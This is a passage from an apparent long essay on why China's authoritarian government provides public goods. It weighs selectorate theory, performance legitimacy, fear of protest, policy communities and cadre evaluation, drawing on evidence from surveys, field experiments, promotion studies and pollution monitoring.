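| Foreign threat | Soviet troops on the border and war with Vietnam in 1979, but better relations with the United States | Little risk of invasion |
| Scarce revenue | Government revenue about to fall from 31% of GDP to 11% by 1995, despite some oil exports | Revenue growing faster than the economy |
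| Risk of unrest | Protests in Beijing in 1976 and 1978 | Frequent local protests |

The high-speed railways, rural pensions and new medical schemes date from the later period, when only the risk of unrest was still strong. Increasingly scarce revenue may have encouraged Deng to seek growth in the earlier period, but the state provided villagers with less. Cooperative medical schemes covered about 90% of villages in the late 1970s but only about 5% by the mid-1980s, after the collectives that funded them had broken up.

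North Korea and Indonesia also cast doubt on this explanation. After 1991 North Korea lost its Soviet aid, still faced American and South Korean forces, and could not feed its people, yet its rulers did not build a developmental state. Indonesia under Suharto had oil and faced no serious threat of invasion, but it used its oil revenue to build more than 60,000 primary schools in the 1970s. The three pressures may help to explain South Korea's industrial planning, but they predict poorly which autocrats provide schooling.

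### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong provides a more favourable test of selectorate theory, because its coalition grew for reasons unrelated to its own spending. Mathew Wong's *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes* estimates that a British governor needed the support of fewer than ten people out of a selectorate of under twenty. After China took over in 1997, a chief executive came to need about 600 votes in an election committee of 1,200. W thus grew many times over while the ratio of W to S stayed at about one half. The comparison case is Singapore, whose political system did not change and whose winning coalition Wong puts at about 1.2 million voters.

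| Spending as a share of GDP | Hong Kong, 1992–96 | Hong Kong, 1997–2001 | Singapore, 1992–96 | Singapore, 1997–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3.0% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Social welfare | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Health | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Together, these three kinds of spending rose by 2.2% of GDP in Hong Kong and fell by 0.5% in Singapore, so Hong Kong gained 2.7 points relative to Singapore. By 2007–11 this relative gain had shrunk to 1.1 points. Corruption, Wong's main measure of private goods, did not clearly change. He suggests this is because corruption depends on the loyalty norm, and hence on W/S.

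The results support the theory only if the formal electors really decide who governs. A chief executive also needs Beijing's approval, and if that approval matters most, the true coalition remained tiny. With just two places to compare, Wong could not test the results statistically. The spending levels also fit the theory poorly, because colonial Hong Kong spent more on all three than Singapore did, despite its far smaller coalition. Singapore's compulsory savings accounts, which help people pay for health care and retirement, may explain part of that gap.

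Housing instead supports Gallagher and Hanson, because a larger coalition gave property developers the power to block a public good. Hong Kong's first chief executive planned a large public building programme, but the developers, who had influence in the election committee, opposed it. He abandoned the plan within a few years, during a recession, and housing spending fell from 2.8% of GDP to 1.5% in 2002–06.

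### Elections and state capacity

Elections are one way to make an autocrat depend on more people. *When Authoritarian Regimes Provide Public Goods* (2026) examined 95 authoritarian regimes between 1970 and 2015 and found that introducing competition between parties was generally associated with lower provision of public goods. Where state capacity (the ability to raise revenue, administer policy and enforce decisions) was already high, at the 75th percentile, adopting multiparty elections was instead associated with a larger budget share for broad public goods. The study concludes that elections give autocrats a motive to provide public goods, but that only capable states can respond to it.

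China has state capacity but no multiparty elections, so this motive cannot account for its public goods. *It's the state, indeed!* (2024) argues that state capacity makes health care and education more equal in autocracies, partly because governments can carry out their policies and collect the money to fund them. That helps to explain how China extended medical insurance so quickly, but not why its leaders decided to do so.

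### The autocracies that failed

South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore attract attention because they succeeded, which makes it easy to mistake whatever they share for the cause of their success. Ethiopia under Mengistu Haile Mariam also had a small ruling group, a radical land reform, armed rebellions, a foreign invasion and no oil wealth, but it suffered a catastrophic famine in the 1980s. A fair comparison would choose regimes by their starting circumstances and count both successes and failures.

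Bueno de Mesquita and Smith made a similar point in a talk at Harvard, published as Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022). They argued that Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng used their discretion to pursue good ideas while Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana pursued bad ones, and that admirers of autocracy remember only the successes. They also reported that coalition size had no significant effect on average growth, only on how much growth varied. This makes East Asia's growth less of a problem for the theory, but only because the theory no longer includes the 2003 book's claim linking larger coalitions to faster growth.

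Yao finds the same spread. Between 1960 and 2010, growth averaged 1.79% a year in autocracies, with a standard deviation of 1.50 points, and 2.33% in democracies, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore each grew by at least 5% a year. If growth rates followed a bell curve, about one autocracy in sixty would grow that fast by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for three in one region, but all three could also sell to rich American consumers, regardless of who was in their ruling coalitions.

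The public goods are harder to attribute to one ruler's good ideas. Schooling kept expanding in South Korea after Park Chung-hee's assassination in 1979 and in Taiwan after Chiang Kai-shek's death in 1975, much as China kept building after Deng.

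## Performance legitimacy and officials' fear of protest

When public goods keep expanding from one ruler to the next, the rulers probably share a reason to provide them, which could be the public's influence. In selectorate theory, people outside the selectorate have little influence unless they revolt, but they have more in two other explanations of China's record.

Performance legitimacy is popular acceptance of a government because of the results it delivers rather than how it was chosen. In this explanation, leaders in Beijing provide public goods because they think the party cannot rule for long without that acceptance. The fear-of-protest explanation is mainly about lower-level officials, who respond to people likely to cause unrest or complain to the officials' superiors. Both explanations describe forms of responsive authoritarianism, in which officials answer some public demands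 even without competitive elections.

The two explanations predict different spending. Leaders who want acceptance should help quiet people as well as angry ones, and should favour benefits that people notice. Officials who fear protest should direct spending to people who can organise, and should spend less once the danger has passed.

### The argument from results

The sociologist Zhao Dingxin distinguishes between governments that people accept because of legal procedures, ideology or performance. The Politic's *Performance Legitimacy* quotes his view that legitimacy based on performance is "intrinsically unstable", because people can see when a government breaks concrete promises. In a recession, Chinese citizens have only the party to blame, and they cannot vote it out as they could an elected government. *Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle*, which Zhao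 co-wrote, attributes China's success more to the state's ability to change policies that have bad side effects than to any single policy.

In *What is the Nature of Authoritarian Regimes?*, MacDonald applies the idea to public goods. The party came to power with credit for resisting Japan and defeating the Nationalists, and gained more by giving villagers land. The Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution used up much of that credit. Economic growth restored some of it, but unrest in the 1990s showed that growth alone was not enough. Hu Jintao and his premier, Wen Jiabao, therefore turned to schools and health care after 2002.

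MacDonald predicts that a regime becomes more responsive when its legitimacy is low and its leaders expect to stay long enough to benefit from slow reforms. He tested this on China's public finances from 2002 to 2011 and found that central transfers to local governments and spending on education and health shifted largely as predicted.

Performance legitimacy can explain such spending only if citizens judge the government by its results and give the central leadership some of the credit. Leaders must also believe that the party's survival depends on this.

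### What people tell interviewers

*Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports the longest independent series of surveys of Chinese people's satisfaction with their government. Harvard's Ash Center designed the surveys, and a Chinese polling firm interviewed more than 31,000 people face to face in eight rounds between 2003 and 2016. The firm did not interview migrants.

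| Share satisfied with | 2003 | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 86% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Provincial government | 75% | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| County government | 52% | 72% | 63% | 74% |
| Township government | 44% | 64% | 55% | 70% |

Satisfaction rose most among the people Hu and Wen's policies were meant to help. On a four-point scale, poorer villagers' rating of their township government rose by 0.76 between 2003 and 2016, compared with 0.42 for richer villagers. These differences largely disappeared when Cunningham and his colleagues accounted for local roads, the income gap between town and country, and the share of local budgets spent on education, health and welfare. This suggests that people noticed the services.

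Public opinion of the government also worsened when its performance did. In 2009, roughly equal numbers of people rated its efforts against corruption good and poor. By 2011, after several scandals and a fatal high-speed train crash near Wenzhou, only 35.5% rated them good. That share had risen to 71.5% by 2016, after Xi's anti-corruption campaign.

Better services can't explain every change in the table, however. Satisfaction with township governments rose by 15 points between January 2015 and March 2016, much faster than clinics or roads could have improved. The anti-corruption campaign may have helped, but such a large jump also suggests that differences between survey rounds affect the results.

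In *Public Goods and Regime Support in Urban China*, Dickson, Landry and colleagues (2016) compared Chinese cities and also found that better public goods increased support for the regime, though the effect was larger for local government than for the centre. The Ash Center's surveys show the same pattern. Poorer villagers' rating of their township government rose by 0.76, while their rating of the central government rose by only 0.04.

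This is a problem for the claim that Beijing provides public goods to earn credit. The central government had little room to improve on 86%, so it had little to gain. MacDonald's theory also requires its legitimacy to have been low in 2003, which seems doubtful unless dissatisfaction with townships counts against the whole regime. The campaign against rural poverty came after 2012, when more than nine in ten people said they were satisfied with the central government. By MacDonald's reasoning, such popular leaders had less need to respond.

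### Allowing for fear

These figures may overstate support, because people in an autocracy have good reason to hide their opinions from an interviewer. A list experiment lets them answer indirectly. Researchers show one random group three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the groups agree with 1.5 and 2.15 statements on average, about 65% of people agree with the sensitive one.

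Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects results from several such experiments. Wenfang Tang found that trust in the national government was only 4 points lower than when people were asked directly. Later experiments found that 62% of people trusted national leaders, 66% had confidence in the national government and 77% supported it. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) put support for Xi at 65% to 70%.

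Carter, Carter and Schick surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and a similar number that November, asking the same questions directly and indirectly, through list experiments. In June, 94% said directly that they supported Xi. Direct support for China's system of government was 86%, but the list experiments put it at just over half. In the list experiments, nearly 40% of people indicated that fear of repression kept them from protesting. Asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest gave that reason. Even the indirect answers may overstate support, since people may suspect that the state is watching an online survey.

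Some evidence weighs against widespread self-censorship. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when researchers told them the party was connected with the survey. But their answers would also stay the same if they assumed the party could see every survey.

The Ash Center's satisfaction figures are therefore probably too high. The trend before 2012 is harder to attribute to fear, because satisfaction with township governments rose much more than satisfaction with Beijing. Support of 50% to 70% would still be high for many elected governments. But if fear keeps two in five people from protesting, the party stays in power only partly because the public accepts it.

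### What would refute it?

Explanations based on performance legitimacy can easily become circular, because the party's survival can be taken as proof that people approve of its performance. The party can also be said to gain legitimacy both when a policy works and when it abandons one that fails. Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, adds that people can approve of leaders and their programmes without thinking that the regime has a moral right to rule.

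A fair test of performance legitimacy has to measure results and public support separately from the party's survival. If support stayed the same where services clearly improved or collapsed, citizens would not be judging the party by results. If leaders ignored easy ways to become more popular, they probably would not believe that their survival depended on popularity. The party survived the famine of the Great Leap Forward, which seems to refute the idea. Defenders can reply that the party still had the support it had won in the revolution, but this can't be checked because nobody measured public opinion in 1960.

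The slowdown since 2021 could provide a better test. China's economy has grown by about 5% a year since 2023, and many families have lost wealth as house prices fell. Slower growth alone need not reduce support, since satisfaction with every level of government rose between 2003 and 2016 even as growth fell from 10% to below 7%. But families may care more about a fall in the value of their homes than about a few points of national growth.

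The evidence so far is too thin to show whether support for the party has held, though there is no clear sign that it has collapsed. The Ash Center's published series ends in 2016. Dong, Kafura and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, found continued optimism between April and June 2025 despite the property slump, but people can be confident about the economy without supporting the party, or can say they are confident because it is safer. The protests of November 2022 were a response to lockdowns as well as economic trouble.

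### An experiment with threats

Evidence on the fear of protest comes from experiments with officials. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted requests on the websites of 2,103 county governments, nearly three-quarters of all counties. In each post, a fictitious citizen asked for help getting the Minimum Livelihood Guarantee (*dibao*), a cash payment to households below a locally set income.

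The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions of a request for help. One contained only the request. The others added a vague threat of collective action, a threat to report the county to higher levels of government, or a claim to be a loyal, long-standing party member. They checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days. China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* gives the response rates.

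| Version of the request | Any reply | Publicly visible reply | Reply with detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Threat of collective action | 31% | 23% | 19% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 30% | 19% | 17% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 26% | 19% | 13% |

The article puts the ordinary response rate at about a third. The two sources agree if the table also includes the counties where the researchers could not post. By the article's estimates, either threat raised the response rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, or about 30% to 35% of the original rate. Party loyalty had no reliable effect.

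The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly, while the threat to tell their superiors did not. Officials may have wanted other dissatisfied people to know that the government was listening. But the experiment cannot fully separate pressure from citizens and pressure from superiors, because a protest can damage an official's standing with his superiors.

Chen and his co-authors expected loyal party members to get better treatment because autocrats need to satisfy their winning coalition. They found no clear effect, but this is only weak evidence against selectorate theory. An ordinary party member belongs at most to the selectorate, and the theory predicts that leaders can neglect such people because they are easy to replace.

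### Writing to the mayor

In *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (2017), Distelhorst and Hou studied the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online channel for questions and complaints that 98% of China's 336 prefecture-level governments had by 2014. In five rounds in 2012 and 2013, they sent 1,225 letters from fictitious unemployed people, migrant workers, entrepreneurs and graduates. The letters asked about matters such as poverty relief, the minimum wage and business taxes.

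The mayors' offices gave helpful answers to 43% of the letters, a higher rate than several studies had found for elected representatives' offices. Offices responded more often in places with more social unrest, which supports the fear-of-protest explanation. They also responded more often where industry and services made up a larger share of the economy. Wealth and the usual measures of state capacity did not predict better service.

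Distelhorst and Hou think that the wish to prevent the next protest explains only part of this. The state learns from letters which policies are failing and where people are angry, but people stop writing if nobody answers. Officials therefore have to improve the service as demand for it grows. Leaders lacked this kind of information in 1959. But letters are better suited to exposing a dishonest township official than a disastrous order from Beijing, because the officials who read them also have to carry out the order.

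A reply is weak evidence that the government provides public goods. The experiments asked only for information, partly for ethical reasons, and an official can explain in a few minutes how to apply for *dibao* and still reject the application. Even when the request included a threat of collective action, fewer than half of the counties replied, so many officials were not very frightened. The experiments show that ordinary people have some influence over officials who did not need their votes, but not that this influence can change a budget.

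### Paying people who could protest

The origin of *dibao* is better evidence that fear of protest can affect government spending. Duckett (2020), in *Neoliberalism, Authoritarian Politics and Social Policy in China*, reports that the government introduced the programme in cities in 1999 to reduce protests by workers laid off by state firms. The central government subsidised it, and spending peaked around the turn of the century, when layoffs were at their height. Officials then tightened the rules until, in practice, the money went only to poor people whom they considered unable to work. A government that fears protest would follow this pattern, spending most while workers were protesting and less afterwards.

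But *dibao* continued after the workers' protests ended, and in 2007 the party-state extended it to the countryside, although rural recipients had never worked for the state firms. Social spending more widely also favours groups that can cause trouble in cities. Duckett argues that authoritarian control lets the party avoid redistribution that would lose it urban support, so people with formal jobs get much better benefits than informal workers. The favoured groups also include many party members, so selectorate theory could explain part of this pattern.

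### Where rural social policy came from

Rural pensions and medical schemes are harder to explain by fear of protest, because their main beneficiaries were old or ill and posed little threat. Duckett and Wang used official documents, leaders' speeches, Chinese research and interviews with people close to the decisions to trace how the party-state adopted both schemes and abolished the farm tax.

Protest had the most influence on the farm tax. In the 1990s villagers resented the tax, but they were angrier about the extra fees that local officials charged. In 1993 the party and the State Council listed 99 fees and fundraising schemes that 24 central ministries and commissions had imposed. From 1996 they circulated reports of serious incidents. But villagers directed most of their anger at local governments, and Beijing did not treat it as an immediate threat to the regime.

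Even so, reform was slow. In 2000 Beijing began an experiment in Anhui that replaced the fees with a higher tax, but it stopped expanding it a year later because local governments feared for their revenue. It tried again in 2002, promising to compensate some of them, and ended the tax altogether from January 2006. Abolition cost little by then, because the tax had fallen from 4% of government revenue in 1998 to less than 1% in 2004. Economists had also argued, after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, that China relied too much on exports and needed villagers to spend more.

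Fear of protest delayed the medical schemes. The Health Ministry had studied rural insurance since the 1980s with partners such as the RAND Corporation, UNICEF and the World Bank. In 1997 the leadership set a target of voluntary schemes across the countryside by 2000. But the schemes collected money from villagers while Beijing was trying to stop local officials from doing so, and the leadership did not provide a subsidy, which would have solved the problem.

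In 2000 the World Health Organization ranked China 188th of 191 countries for how fairly people paid for health care. The ranking embarrassed the party-state and helped persuade it to announce new rural health schemes in late 2002, with central subsidies for poorer areas. SARS then caused further embarrassment by showing how dangerous it was for villagers to avoid doctors because of the cost. This kept rural health high on the agenda until the schemes became national policy in 2006.

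Pensions also began as a proposal by officials. Local governments experimented with them from the mid-1980s, and by 1998 voluntary schemes covered 82 million farmers. Zhu Rongji, who became premier that year, then blocked further reform because he worried about corruption and the cost of rescuing failed schemes. The labour ministry later resumed the experiments and, from 2006 to 2008, studied eight counties with Japan's development agency. In 2009, after the global financial crisis reduced exports, the government approved pilots in a tenth of all counties. It had aimed to cover every eligible villager by 2020 but extended the programme nationwide by the end of 2012.

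Wen told officials in 2009 that villagers would "dare to consume" if they no longer feared poverty in old age. Relying on the pension to boost the economy was a gamble, because it is so small that it could raise consumption much only if younger villagers also saved less. An earlier official report had argued that pensions would promote rural stability, but Duckett and Wang found little evidence that villagers were protesting over a lack of pensions. The report may have mentioned unrest to get the leaders' attention.

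Duckett and Wang conclude that the main impetus came from policy communities, meaning networks of officials, researchers and international organisations working on the same problem. These networks kept proposals alive for years, and leaders adopted them when an outside shock made them look like solutions to an economic problem. This explains the timing and design of the schemes better than fear of protest or a general wish for legitimacy. It also shows that a government can act for people who have no power over it because officials with budgets and careers to defend want the programme.

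But expert advice alone does not explain why leaders agreed to pay, since many of the same proposals had failed in the 1990s, when money was tighter and Zhu had other priorities. Government revenue then rose by 22% in 2001, which made subsidies easier to afford. Duckett and Wang also argue that China's leaders apparently feared a general loss of legitimacy as well as particular groups of challengers, and that Hu and Wen added social development to economic growth as a reason for people to accept the party. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since the leaders decided in private and their speeches would have praised the new policies whatever the motive.

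## Cadre evaluation and the war on air pollution

Once leaders in Beijing decide to pay for a public good, they need officials in more than 300 prefecture-level cities and nearly 3,000 counties to deliver it. Their main tool is cadre evaluation, in which higher levels of the party-state score officials against targets and decide their promotion. Its admirers think it makes officials compete to govern well, as elections are supposed to do. If they are right, cadre evaluation helps explain how a government with a small winning coalition can provide for everyone else.

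### How superiors score officials

Beijing gives targets to the provinces, which divide them among their cities, and cities pass them on to counties and townships. Each level often raises the target a little to protect itself against shortfalls further down. Since 1984, officials at each level have managed the careers of those one level below.

A soft target is a general aim, such as richer cultural life, that superiors can hardly measure. A hard target has a number and a deadline. The strictest hard targets are veto targets (*yipiao foujue*), because an official who misses one loses credit for everything else he achieved that year.

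*Meritocracy or Patronage* (Su and Tao, 2024) reproduces the scoresheet that Laiwu, a district in Shandong province, used to evaluate its township leaders in 2017. These are some of its 38 items.

| Item | Points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Party work, including propaganda, stability and handling complaints | 230 |
| Attracting businesses and investment | 100 |
| Construction projects | 100 |
| Government revenue | 80 |
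| Food safety | 50 |
| Poverty reduction | 40 |
| Energy saving and environmental protection | 40 |
| Education | 10 |
| Health services | 10 |

A township leader in Laiwu could earn ten times as many points by attracting investors as by improving clinics. But the district's veto targets covered birth control, workplace safety, public order, energy saving, food safety, pollution, fees on farmers and deaths in fires. None concerned economic growth. Preventing certain harms therefore mattered much more than one would infer from the points alone.

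The scores are only part of an official's rating. Colleagues and subordinates also grade him on virtue, ability, diligence, achievement and integrity, and the party committee above him makes the final judgement. These ratings barely distinguish between officials. In 2021 Gansu province assessed 2,038 and rated almost 99% "excellent" or "competent".

National rules penalize officials for bad ratings but do not require high ratings for promotion. Officials cannot be promoted unless at least two-thirds of voters rate them competent or better, and they may lose their posts if more than a third rate them incompetent. Su and Tao conclude that the system exists mainly to stop officials neglecting their duties, not to find the most talented.

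Cadre evaluation also came too late to explain China's early growth. The party began testing it on county leaders in 1988 and extended it to all leading officials only in 1998. Even in 2006, Zhejiang and Jiangsu, two of the richest provinces, did not use it for their city leaders.

Cadre evaluation explains how China delivers public goods, but not why its leaders choose to provide them. Laiwu's leaders could have given clinics 100 points and investment 10 when scoring officials. In 1959, similar career pressures led officials to take too much grain from starving villages.

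### Does performance earn promotion?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005), who studied 254 provincial leaders who served between 1979 and 1995. They found that leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. But Ran Tao and colleagues (2010) could not reproduce the result after correcting errors in the data.

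Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) instead studied rank within the Central Committee. Personal ties affected members' rank, but economic growth did not. In the committee elected in 2002, officials with ties to Deng Xiaoping ranked 14 percentile points above the average member, although Deng had died five years earlier.

Economic performance may matter more for promotion at lower levels of government. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) compared provinces, cities and counties between 1999 and 2007 and found that good economic results helped only county leaders win promotion. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) found that growth also helped provincial leaders, but only those with ties to top leaders. Eun Kyong Choi, John Givens and Andrew MacDonald (2021) found that growth did not affect provincial promotions and that ties mattered only under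 Xi.

| Study | Officials | Years | Effect of faster growth | Effect of personal ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhou | Provincial | 1979–1995 | Helps | Not tested |
| Tao and colleagues | Provincial | 1979–2002 | None | Not tested |
| Shih, Adolph and Liu | Central Committee | 1982–2002 | None | Help |
| Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim | Provincial | 1993–2009 | Helps officials with ties | None on their own |
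| Landry, Lü and Duan | Provincial, city and county | 1999–2007 | Helps county leaders, hurts provincial party secretaries | Help provincial and county party secretaries |
| Choi, Givens and MacDonald | Provincial | 1989–2018 | None | Help under Xi |
| Su and Tao | Provincial | 1978–2020 | None | Help |

To resolve the dispute for cities, the economist Michael Wiebe collected data on city leaders and found no link between growth and promotion in any statistical model he tried, as he describes in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021). He then repeated the main studies that had found a link. According to Su and Tao, Chen and Kung's result for mayors disappeared once Wiebe corrected how they had recorded promotions. Another study's effect for leaders over 51 disappeared when he dropped two minor control variables. The county result of Landry and his co-authors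 held up, but Wiebe cautions that it is only a correlation. He suggests that local officials may have pursued growth for the tax revenue, especially after a 1994 reform moved much of local governments' revenue to Beijing.

Su and Tao's own study covers the longest period, following every provincial party secretary and governor from 1978 to 2020, a combined total of about 2,600 years in office. It counts an official as tied to the current top leader if the two had worked together at a similar rank for at least a year. In an average year, 10.7% of the officials were promoted. A tie raised an official's chance of promotion by 7.5 percentage points, after allowing for age, education, province and other factors.

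A talented official may both attract powerful patrons and deserve promotion, so Su and Tao also compared each official with himself over time. When a new top leader takes over, some provincial officials gain a former colleague at the top and others lose one, although their abilities have not changed. By this method, a tie added an estimated 17.5 points, though anything from about 5 to 30 points is consistent with the data.

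Their results rule out a large effect of growth on promotion. The margin of error in their first comparison implies that a growth record one standard deviation better than average raises the yearly chance of promotion by at most 0.9 percentage points. For provincial leaders over the whole period, knowing the right person therefore mattered far more than growth.

The evidence is less clear under Xi. A tie to him was worth about 11 points, compared with 9 for a tie to Hu and 13 for a tie to Jiang, so these figures do not show that loyalty became more important after 2012. There are fewer than 500 observations for Xi's years, and a growth effect of up to about 5 points is still possible. The data also stop before Xi's third term.

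Researchers disagree even about whether political ties help officials win promotion. Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2020) found that Central Committee members who shared a home town or university with a Politburo member were 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to join the Politburo. Their data include the Mao years, and they measured ties differently. Manion (2023), in *Political Selection in China*, reviews why such studies disagree so widely. Su and Tao say she leans towards the view that patronage decides promotions at the top and performance decides them at the bottom. They reject this view because county leaders also need loyal allies.

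This division would fit selectorate theory well. Provincial leaders sit on the Central Committee and may belong to the winning coalition, so the top leader has good reason to choose them for loyalty. County leaders are no threat to him, so their superiors can choose them for competence. But the evidence for counties comes largely from a single study.

### Death ceilings

Targets can also change what officials report instead of what they do. In 2004 the central government began setting annual "death ceilings" for each province, covering traffic accidents, fires, workplace accidents and similar categories. Exceeding a ceiling could block officials' promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, 2017) compared the ceilings with the deaths that provinces reported. The reported numbers bunched just below the ceilings, and very few fell just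 above them.

Real safety measures would rarely produce this pattern, because accidents are partly random. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 100 deaths and makes its roads safe enough to expect 95. If the deaths are independent, the toll will exceed 100 in more than one year in four. To cut that risk to 1%, the province would have to bring the expected number down to about 79, and in most years the toll would then be well below the ceiling. A province that regularly reports 98 or 99 deaths is probably adjusting its figures.

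The bunching could also occur without altered reports, because officials near their limit in November might shut mines or dangerous roads until January, which would save lives for a few weeks. Monthly figures could help separate the two explanations. If officials shut mines, coal output and injuries should fall along with deaths, but if only deaths fall, altered reports are more likely.

A better check is to use records kept by people whom the target does not affect. The public health researchers Guoqing Hu, Timothy Baker and Susan Baker (2011) did this for traffic deaths by comparing police figures with death registers. The police reported that the death rate fell by 27% between 2002 and 2007, but the registers showed a rate about twice as high and no significant decline.

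The ceilings seem to have made some workplaces safer while making the official totals less trustworthy. Fisman and Wang found that reported deaths fell further in provinces that also tied the careers of city officials to safety. The drop could reflect safer workplaces or more cheating, but company records suggest that at least some of the improvement was real. Worker deaths were lower in provinces where promotion depended on safety quotas, and the whole difference came from politically connected companies, whose violations inspectors were probably more inclined to ignore.

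### When smog was tolerable

Air pollution followed a similar course at first. Cities measured PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, and converted the readings into a daily index. A day below 100 counted as a "blue sky day", and cities needed enough of these to qualify for an environmental award. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang (2014) examined 113 cities between 2001 and 2010 and found that about half reported suspiciously many days just below the cut-off.

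Beijing set some serious pollution targets. The five-year plan that began in 2006 required a 10% cut in sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and officials reported a 14% cut. But the government had no target for PM2.5, the particles under 2.5 micrometres that penetrate deepest into the lungs, and did not publish PM2.5 readings.

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing put a monitor on its roof and began posting hourly PM2.5 readings on Twitter. Chinese officials asked it to stop. China soon blocked Twitter, but people copied the readings onto Chinese sites and noticed that the embassy often called the air hazardous on days when the city called it slightly polluted. In November 2011 Pan Shiyi, a property developer with millions of followers online, asked his followers whether China should adopt a PM2.5 standard, and tens of thousands voted for one.

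The government gave way within months. In early 2012 it adopted a yearly average standard of 35 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre and told 74 cities to publish live readings by January 2013. That month Beijing had the worst smog on record. On 12 January the embassy's monitor showed 886 micrograms, about 25 times the new yearly standard, and this time the state media reported the pollution prominently.

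### The action plan

In September 2013 the State Council published a plan to cut air pollution, with targets for 2017. Provinces signed agreements with the central government and divided the cuts among their cities. The cities closed small coal boilers, fitted filters to power stations and steelworks, and took old vehicles off the road. In March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war on pollution".

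| Region | Target for PM2.5, 2013–2017 | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei | −25% | −40% |
| Yangtze River Delta, around Shanghai | −20% | −34% |
| Pearl River Delta, around Guangzhou | −15% | −28% |

The city of Beijing had a separate target of about 60 micrograms and reported 58, down from almost 90 in 2013.

From the end of 2015, Beijing also sent inspection teams to the provinces. Acting with the authority of the party leadership, they took complaints from the public and questioned senior officials. By the end of 2017 they had visited every province, and the party-state had punished about 18,000 officials. Most received only warnings or similar penalties, but provincial leaders could no longer leave pollution to their environmental bureaus alone.

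These results would mean little if cities had altered the new readings as they had the old ones. The main safeguard was to take measurement away from local officials, who had collected and reported the old readings. Between 2012 and 2014, automatic monitors that sent their data directly to Beijing replaced that system. In 2016 the environment ministry took over operation of the main stations and hired contractors to maintain them.

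The switch to automatic monitoring made it possible to measure the earlier cheating. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 separate comparisons of PM10 readings just before and just after the day of the switch. The air itself should not change abruptly on that day, so any jump must come from the reporting. Readings immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, which means that cities had been leaving out about a quarter of their pollution. Under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

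The false readings had harmed people as well as misleading Beijing. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose when automatic monitoring began, which suggests that residents would have protected themselves earlier if they had known how bad the air was.

Because of this jump, comparisons between the old and new readings understate the later cuts in pollution. A city that cut its real PM10 by a quarter while changing monitoring systems would have reported no progress.

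Some officials tried to deceive the new monitors too. In Xi'an, staff of the local environmental bureau stuffed cotton gauze into the air intakes. In 2018 a court convicted 16 people in Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi, of interfering with six stations about a hundred times. Such tampering can distort a city's figures, but it can hardly account for the national decline in pollution, which satellites confirm. Particulate pollution in China fell by 41% between 2013 and 2022, according to estimates from the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, which Greenstone leads. If the improvement lasts, it will add about two years to the average life.

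The air has continued to improve. Average PM2.5 across 339 cities was 28 micrograms per cubic metre in 2025, down from 29.3 the year before, and Beijing's was 27, less than a third of its 2013 level. Both figures are still more than five times the World Health Organization's guideline of 5.

Unlike the disease reporting system that failed in Wuhan, the monitors do not depend on officials to pass on bad news that could damage their careers.

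### Clean where it counts

Officials can still concentrate on the places where Beijing measures, even when the readings are automatic. In *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (2020), Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang showed this for rivers. A water monitor picks up pollution from factories upstream but not from those just downstream, so local officials have a reason to regulate the upstream factories more strictly.

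Polluting factories just upstream of a water-quality monitor emitted at least 57% less of the main pollutant than similar factories just downstream. Their productivity was also at least 24% lower, because they had to use money and labour to clean up. This productivity gap appeared only after the government linked officials' promotion to water readings, and it came mainly from cities whose leaders still had good career prospects.

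This is some of the best evidence that targets change behaviour, and it seems to conflict with the finding that performance hardly affects promotion. But officials may believe that results matter more for promotion than they do. A target can also work as a minimum, so that missing it ends a career while beating it by a wide margin brings no extra reward. Studies that test for a steady rise in promotions with each extra point of growth would miss this effect.

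The same narrow focus caused hardship in the winter of 2017, the deadline for the action plan. Cities in northern China had to replace household coal stoves with gas or electric heating, and officials converted roughly four million homes that year. Officials had a target for replacing stoves but not for keeping homes warm, and many removed the stoves before the gas pipes were ready. Gas then ran short across the north. In one county in Hebei, primary school pupils had lessons outside in the sun because their classrooms were colder. In early December the environment ministry told 28 cities to let people burn coal where the new heating did not work.

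### Why Beijing acted

Cadre evaluation explains why pollution fell so quickly after 2013, but not why Beijing waited until then. Officials had worked to targets for years, and the sulphur target had already shown that the system could reduce pollution when leaders wanted it to.

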